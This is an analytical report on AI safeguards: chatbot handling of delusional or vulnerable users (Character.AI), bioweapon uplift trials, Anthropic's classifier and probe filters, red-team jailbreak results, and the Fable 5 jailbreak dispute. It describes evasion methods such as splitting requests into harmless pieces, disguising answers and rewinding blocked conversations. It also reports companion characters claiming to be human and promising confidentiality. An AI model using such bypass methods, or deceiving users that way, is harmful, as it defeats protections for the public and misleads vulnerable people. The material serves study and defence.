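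Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee a good response. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from an imaginary man who gradually develops psychosis, and sent them to 15 models, one message a day. Claude Opus 4.5 first treated his messages as possible signs of illness on day 5, and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognised the illness consistently, but never advised him to step away from the chatbot, even though it was part of his delusion. With only one conversation per model, small differences in timing mean little. All 15 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

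### Character.AI and companionship for minors

Better replies may not be enough if the product encourages people to become attached to a chatbot. Character.AI let users talk to characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. According to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, its marketing promised "AI that feels alive".

Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, aged 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations, which the judge had to take as true at that stage. Sewell became addicted to the app and believed that he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. The characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and many insisted that they were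 real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Google, citing its safety policies, had earlier refused to release a chatbot that the same founders built there.

Better training could have corrected some of this. Developers can train a model to admit that it is a machine, refuse to pose as a licensed therapist and drop the role when a user seems to be in danger. Recognizing that danger takes more than spotting dangerous words, because the final messages quoted in the complaint refer to coming home and never mention suicide. But the company was selling a warm, always available companion, and a model can provide that for a 14-year-old exactly as its developer intends.

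Character.AI argued that its app was not a product under liability law and that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 the judge let the case continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The defendants agreed to settle this case and four others in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, so no court decided whether the design had caused Sewell's death.

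Character.AI first restricted the content of minors' chats and later restricted their access. On the day Garcia sued, it announced steps to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later it announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, effective 25 November 2025. In that announcement, quoted in Futurism's *Scratch That*, the company acknowledged concerns about the effects on teenagers even "when content controls work perfectly". More refusals by the model would not remove those concerns, because they are about the product.

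Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its users' conversations became an asset for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The proposed sale also included data from the company's safety work, namely the risk scores it had given to users it flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one character posing as a therapist had told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Training could have stopped the model from promising confidentiality, but whether the chats stayed private depended on the company.

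On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will continue and that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories. The sale still needs the bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

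### What only the product can do

A model can guess a user's age from the conversation, but it can't check an identity document or close an account. Character.AI introduced age checks along with its ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the checks immediately raised questions about how they would work. Teenagers could still use other features, so the 2.1 million minors' accounts don't show that the ban failed. But that count leaves out any teenager who registered as an adult.

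Time limits are another product decision. Before the ban took effect, Character.AI limited minors to two hours of chat a day and then lowered the limit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives some support to such limits, because it found that declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer chats. These statements may keep people talking, or long chats may produce them, so a time limit might help less than the correlation suggests. A model can suggest a break, but it can end a conversation only if the product lets it. Claude Opus 4.1 ended one on the last day of the test by Sterna and colleagues, using an ability that Anthropic had introduced for the model's welfare rather than the user's.

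Referring users to other people for help depends on both the model and the product. The model may detect a problem before any person does. According to the complaint, Sewell's therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media for his decline. A company can show a helpline link automatically, as Character.AI did when a chat touched on suicide, or let parents see how their child uses the service. It also has to decide how readily to refer users. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the imaginary man to step away from the chatbot, which Sterna and colleagues considered premature. An unneeded helpline link does little harm. Ending the conversation could do more, especially if the user has nobody else to talk to, so a company should make sure users can reach a person before it cuts them off.

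## Biological weapons: refusing questions and controlling materials

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a plan, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release it. A language model can help with the plan and coach someone through other steps, but it can't supply materials or do the lab work. Many more steps remain between a model's answer and harm than between a finished phishing email and harm, so there are more chances to stop the attacker. People disagree about how much a model's refusal adds to those other obstacles.

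### The case for and against refusing

On one view, refusals protect very little. The information is already in textbooks and scientific papers, and the hard steps are in the laboratory, where they depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing experiments. Refusals also hinder students, doctors and vaccine researchers. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

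The opposing view is that a capable model can replace missing expertise. It can pick out the relevant material from thousands of papers, find the mistake in a plan and answer follow-up questions at any time. An attacker used to need a willing expert for that. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They write for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

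Even if the laboratory is the main bottleneck, refusals could still matter. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and then a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, so the whole attempt has a 1% chance of success. If a model's help raises the chance of a workable plan to 90%, the overall chance rises to 1.8%. That is an increase of only 0.8 percentage points, but a relative increase of 80%. If the laboratory work were more difficult, both overall chances would be lower, but the relative increase would still be 80%.

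The first side needs two further claims to conclude that refusals are nearly useless. One is that planning was already easy. If the attacker could reach a 0.9 chance of planning successfully with a search engine, even a perfect model could raise the total by only 11%. The other is that a model doesn't help much with lab work. If it also doubled the chance of success there to 0.04, the total would reach 0.036. Both claims can be tested, at least in part.

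### What the uplift trials found

Researchers call the help that a model adds beyond existing tools "uplift", and usually measure it by giving some people a model and others only the internet. OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The main criticism, which OpenAI acknowledged as a limit, is that the trial tested whether people could find information, not whether they could acquire materials or make anything.

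Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked there for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, with goals but no instructions.

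Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This supports the first position, but only weakly, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The 80% increase in the invented example is well inside that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

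The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. It had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of it succeeded at the task of keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of 0.74 to 2.62 included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

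The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they were beginners at both biology and using AI, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help novices more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong ones and used those. Only 29 made a final attempt with materials and a method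 that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice from the models. Some of the people who got bad advice might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of how many would have succeeded with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often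 did better than the novices using them, so people who learn to use the models well could gain more. These results count against the claim that planning was already easy, although answering test questions is not the same as planning an attack.

People with basic university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues' trial provides only limited evidence about such people. Half of the participants came from biological fields, but 84% of all participants rated as novices on a survey of their biology experience. On the task of keeping cells alive, the researchers found no clear sign that the benefit of AI depended on that experience.

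The newest trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), adds little evidence. The AI company gave novices five hours to write a plan with either its own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. This was a sensible test of marginal risk, since an attacker could already use Kimi K3. But the sample was very small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a trial it also describes as not statistically significant.

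Even large uplift in laboratory skill wouldn't increase attacks proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their judgement implies that other obstacles would greatly limit the effect of uplift, but a doubling would still be very serious.

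### Why results with and without safeguards both matter

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial measured what the models could contribute without external safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. A company needs both kinds of measurement to tell how much protection its safeguards provide.

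A test without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by getting around them or stealing the model. A test with safeguards shows how hard they are to get around. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result can mislead when a company reports it alone. A model that gives no dangerous help when tested with safeguards may be well protected, or it may not know enough to help. If it doesn't know enough, its successor could be dangerous even with the same safeguards. If a model gives dangerous help when tested without safeguards, a regulator can't tell from that result alone whether an ordinary user could get the same help.

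The related article *Mind the Mitigation Gap* illustrates this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the test, so its refusals kept less knowledge from users. At the time, Anthropic published results only for versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google published results only for Gemini with its safeguards on, so readers couldn't compare the two companies or work out how much either one's safeguards achieved.

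Publishing all results in detail could help attackers choose a model and find where its defences are weak. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give capability results to approved government bodies, along with a minimum of public reporting.

### Anthropic's filters

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied them to models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such weapons, including models for which it couldn't rule this out. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected a non-expert attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because a trick that works only once would not help such an attacker much.

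Claude's training to refuse remained the first layer of defense. Classifiers then checked conversations as they happened, and slower, more powerful ones looked for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, hired firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and prepared to retrain its classifiers quickly. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for access without the real-time filters.

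The classifiers are language models. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemicals. Anthropic then uses AI to generate many training examples from the constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that reads the user's input and another that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. If the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

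In tests, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also ran a public challenge with eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic later counted only one universal jailbreak from its bug bounty, presumably because a person could get all eight answers without finding a single method that worked for every question.

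Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that attackers could still hide a request in harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read separately. The second version therefore reads the question and answer together, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computing power needed, Anthropic added a lightweight first check called a probe, which looks for signs of harmful content in the main model's internal calculations. If the probe finds something suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the exchange, but most conversations never reach that stage.

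| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38% more | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | one, in a bug bounty | none in over 1,700 hours of red teaming |

Reducing wrongful refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of harmless queries would cut them from 3.8 million to 500,000 per billion queries. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts against the second version and found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Such an attack may still exist, but an attacker with ordinary skills would probably find the system very hard to beat.

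Red teaming was useful here because Anthropic could act on what it found. In one experiment, the company trained a classifier on variations of the attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless biology in one set of questions, with false alarms rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. (That set consists of advanced science questions, so ordinary users would see far fewer.)

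The design also makes the distinction between model and system less clear, because the classifiers sit outside the model but the probe reads what happens inside it. Companies can change these filters much faster than they can retrain a large model, and can switch them off for a vetted laboratory.

Jailbreaks often make a model less competent. On a general test of advanced science, some reduced the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker might then receive a long, confident answer with serious mistakes that a novice would be unlikely to notice. Other jailbreaks reduced the score less, so Anthropic can't count on jailbroken answers being wrong.

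The protections are weakest against someone who needs only a little help. In 2025 Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Such limited access would badly disrupt months of coaching, but it might be enough for an attacker who could get a complete plan in an afternoon. Anthropic thought the quick attack was less likely but said it wasn't sure. Better models probably make it more likely, since they can do more work in a single answer.

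Filters also have to be switched on to work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Red teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this, because the fault was in where Anthropic had applied them.

### The thresholds in autumn 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5, whose biology blocks it had cut by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms.

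In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In a test quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), teams of experts used the model for up to 16 hours on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the time without it. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

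Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. He also doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden improvement in advance. His worry seems fair, since the model's remaining weakness is its judgement, and the next model's judgement could be better. Unless a threshold score is set beforehand, a company can also easily dismiss each modest increase as not quite enough.

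The answer a biologist gets depends on who they are as well as what they ask. Biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead of the more restricted Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting applicants gives the company some of the context that a question alone lacks.

It doesn't show what a scientist intends, though. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists in five cases where their use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The research could also have had a legitimate purpose, and the scientists were already trained, unlike the beginners in most uplift trials.

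### Controlling materials and preparing for an outbreak

Before it ships an order, a company that makes DNA can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and it can find out who the customer is. It has one advantage over an AI company because it sees what the customer will receive, not just a question about it. Relatively few companies sell DNA, so there are also far fewer places to put a check than there are sources of information.

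Tests of screening have found serious gaps. In a 2024 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that screening should have stopped. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software often missed. The team worked entirely on computers and worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This was also red teaming, applied to a defence outside the AI company, and it led to a repair much as red teaming a model can.

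The law has been slower. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but suppliers willing to lose those customers could ignore it. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In September 2026, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, was still describing gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research. The European Commission proposed rules for suppliers in December 2025. While screening is optional, suppliers that screen lose time and some customers, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

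Even perfect screening wouldn't block every route to a biological weapon. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state with its own laboratories can mostly get both, so other governments have to deter it. Chatbot refusals are aimed at lone attackers and small groups.

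Public-health preparedness helps regardless of who the attacker is. Monitoring for unusual infections, stocks of protective equipment, and fast vaccine production all reduce the damage once an outbreak begins. In the invented example, AI raised the chance of a successful attack from 0.01 to 0.018. If better preparation cut the harm from each attack by 44%, the expected harm would return to about its original level. The same preparation would also help against natural epidemics, so it is worth having even if the first position is right about AI.

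But preparedness can't protect the first people infected, and governments need years to build it, which is too slow to keep up with new model releases. An AI company can update a classifier within days. The filters use about 1% more computing power and wrongly refuse one in 2,000 harmless queries, so they don't need to prevent many attacks to be worthwhile.

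## Claude Fable 5: layered safeguards, a jailbreak and a government order

Computer security is harder to filter than weapons biology because defenders routinely do the same work as attackers. Both look for vulnerabilities (software flaws that could let an intruder in) and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). A company that blocks all such work also blocks the people who repair software.

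On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two forms of a model that was exceptionally good at both tasks. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same trained network with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past those safeguards, the US government restricted access and Anthropic switched both forms off for everyone. Both became available again on 1 July.

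### The layers around Fable 5

The first layer is Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic tested single harmful requests across 16 policy areas with the other safeguards off, the model gave a harmless response about 97% of the time. An attacker who can keep rephrasing a request needs to get past this layer only once.

The next safeguards are two filters, one a probe and the other a separate language model, built much like Anthropic's biology classifiers. When a request is blocked on most of the company's products, Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the product tells the user about the switch. This is much less annoying for an innocent user than a refusal, and it leaves an attacker with a much weaker model. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

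Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system with its owner's permission to test it | Block, until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
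| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, though some mistakes are likely |

Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block any request that did not look very clearly safe. It calls the probably harmless requests that the filter blocks the "safety margin", and made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. A larger margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also gives some protection against small jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the filter reaches work that was probably harmless.

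Monitoring afterwards covers misuse that the filters can't detect from a single conversation. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. Finally, trusted access lets approved users work without some of the filters. At launch these users were mainly the partners in Project Glasswing, who were already using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software.

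Anthropic's early data showed the filters triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a security researcher or a biologist could meet them daily, while someone drafting letters might never notice them. Anthropic was sending most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. The safeguards also took staff away from other teams, as Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

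### The arithmetic of layers

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but real layers may share weaknesses.

Suppose 1,000 attacks meet such a defence and 100 get past the first layer, 50 of them using a disguise that also works on the other two. Those 50 all succeed, so the defence misses 5% of attacks, fifty times as many as if the layers failed independently. A company that tested each layer separately would still find a 10% miss rate. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would not stop any of the 50.

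A new layer therefore helps most if it uses information the other layers don't. Refusal training and a text classifier both depend on a request's wording, so the same wording might get past both. The probe uses the model's internal activity, and monitoring and identity checks use evidence from outside the conversation.

The probe and the language model behind it combine in another way, because the language model sees only what the probe sends it. Both have to notice an attack in order to stop it. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, the pair would miss 19%, which is worse than either alone. The benefit is in false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests, the pair would block only 1%. This arrangement works well if the probe is very sensitive, since the language model can clear most of the innocent conversations that the probe flags. (All of these numbers are invented,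 and Anthropic does not publish the real ones for each stage.)

### What the red teams found

Anthropic says that its own staff, governments and outside firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. The largest effort it describes in detail was a public contest with the security company Gray Swan. Contestants attacked Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Anthropic reports that they found no universal jailbreak and got the model to complete two individual tasks, both fairly simple. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

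These results probably overstate the protection, because contestants couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after the filters blocked it. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it had up to 400 exchanges to get a model to complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. All three models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Fable 5's underlying model was the most capable of the three at hacking, so most of the improvement presumably came from the filters. Part of the improvement came from Fable 5's stricter filter rules, since the older models' filters were meant to let more through.

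The UK government's AI Security Institute got further than the contestants. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against treating the time this took as a measure of robustness, because the testing window was short and the methods were new.

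Trajectory Labs, a contractor, also bypassed the safeguards. After five days adapting an approach that had worked on an earlier version of the filters, it used Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Anthropic had described its safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break, and expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It aimed to make a serious jailbreak slow and expensive enough that monitoring would catch it before anyone used it widely.

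### The order of 12 June

The first public claim of a jailbreak came soon after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards with a prompt, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Layered safeguards make such claims hard to judge from a screenshot, because an attacker who overcomes the trained refusals has achieved little if the classifiers still block the dangerous answers.

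Amazon's report had far greater consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. On Friday officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. At about 5.20 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the US Department of Commerce. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

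The directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The order therefore restricted who could use the model, although the reported fault was in the model's behavior. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

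### The dispute over Amazon's report

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic. Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments about security risks. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

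Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is the only source for these results and for the claim that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

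Katie Moussouris, an independent expert who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the model had done what defenders need every AI model to do. However, Anthropic gave her the report, and Axios quotes no other outside specialist who had read it.

Unnamed sources gave the government's view that Anthropic had been overconfident. One said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. If that is right, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer the concern. The same small breach is more worrying in Fable 5 because a larger breach would expose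 abilities the other models don't have.

Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that withdrawing a model over one would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. That is a strong objection to the order. The company's description of the incident is less convincing. It wrote that the jailbreak involved only routine defensive work, yet in its own rules it classifies writing exploits as high-risk and says that Fable 5 blocks automatic exploit generation. Judging from Anthropic's account, the filters seem to have missed something they were supposed to stop. The miss probably did little harm, but whether a small breach makes a larger one more likely is a separate question.

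To resolve the dispute, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that government researchers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this praise also reached the public through Anthropic. If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the new classifier interrupts programmers more often to block help that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

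Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. One person told Axios that the order had created a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

### Scoring a jailbreak

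Part of the difficulty in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Security specialists have long had a common scale for software vulnerabilities. In July Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it was developing with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
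- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or types of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers cannot lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

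The same behaviour can therefore score differently over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been extremely valuable to an attacker. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would score zero.

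This is close to the test of marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024, and it makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But it makes one company's score depend on what other companies release. If a rival sold an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers would be better equipped, but a jailbreak of Fable 5 would score lower. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so a low score doesn't mean the overall danger is low.

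It also matters who does the scoring. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's finding would have offered no capability gain and would probably have been rated level 0. A government is unlikely to accept that rating from the company whose model is under review unless it can run the comparison itself.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk security work differ in their context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". An employee testing a bank's defences with the bank's permission may need the same exploit as a thief. Here an AI company is making the argument from the phishing case about its own product.

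An identity check can supply some of the missing context. Suppose 9,900 legitimate testers and 100 criminals ask for exploits in much the same words. Blocking every request stops everyone. If the company instead verifies applicants and approves 6,000 testers and, by mistake, 2 criminals, it can serve most of the testers while still stopping 98% of the criminals. A filter that reads only the request could not do this if the wording is the same.

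Whether two criminals are acceptable depends on what they could do with the model. They might have stolen someone's account, or be real professionals who go beyond what their client has authorised. Verification works better if monitoring continues afterwards, because the company can link suspicious activity to a real name and the user has something to lose.

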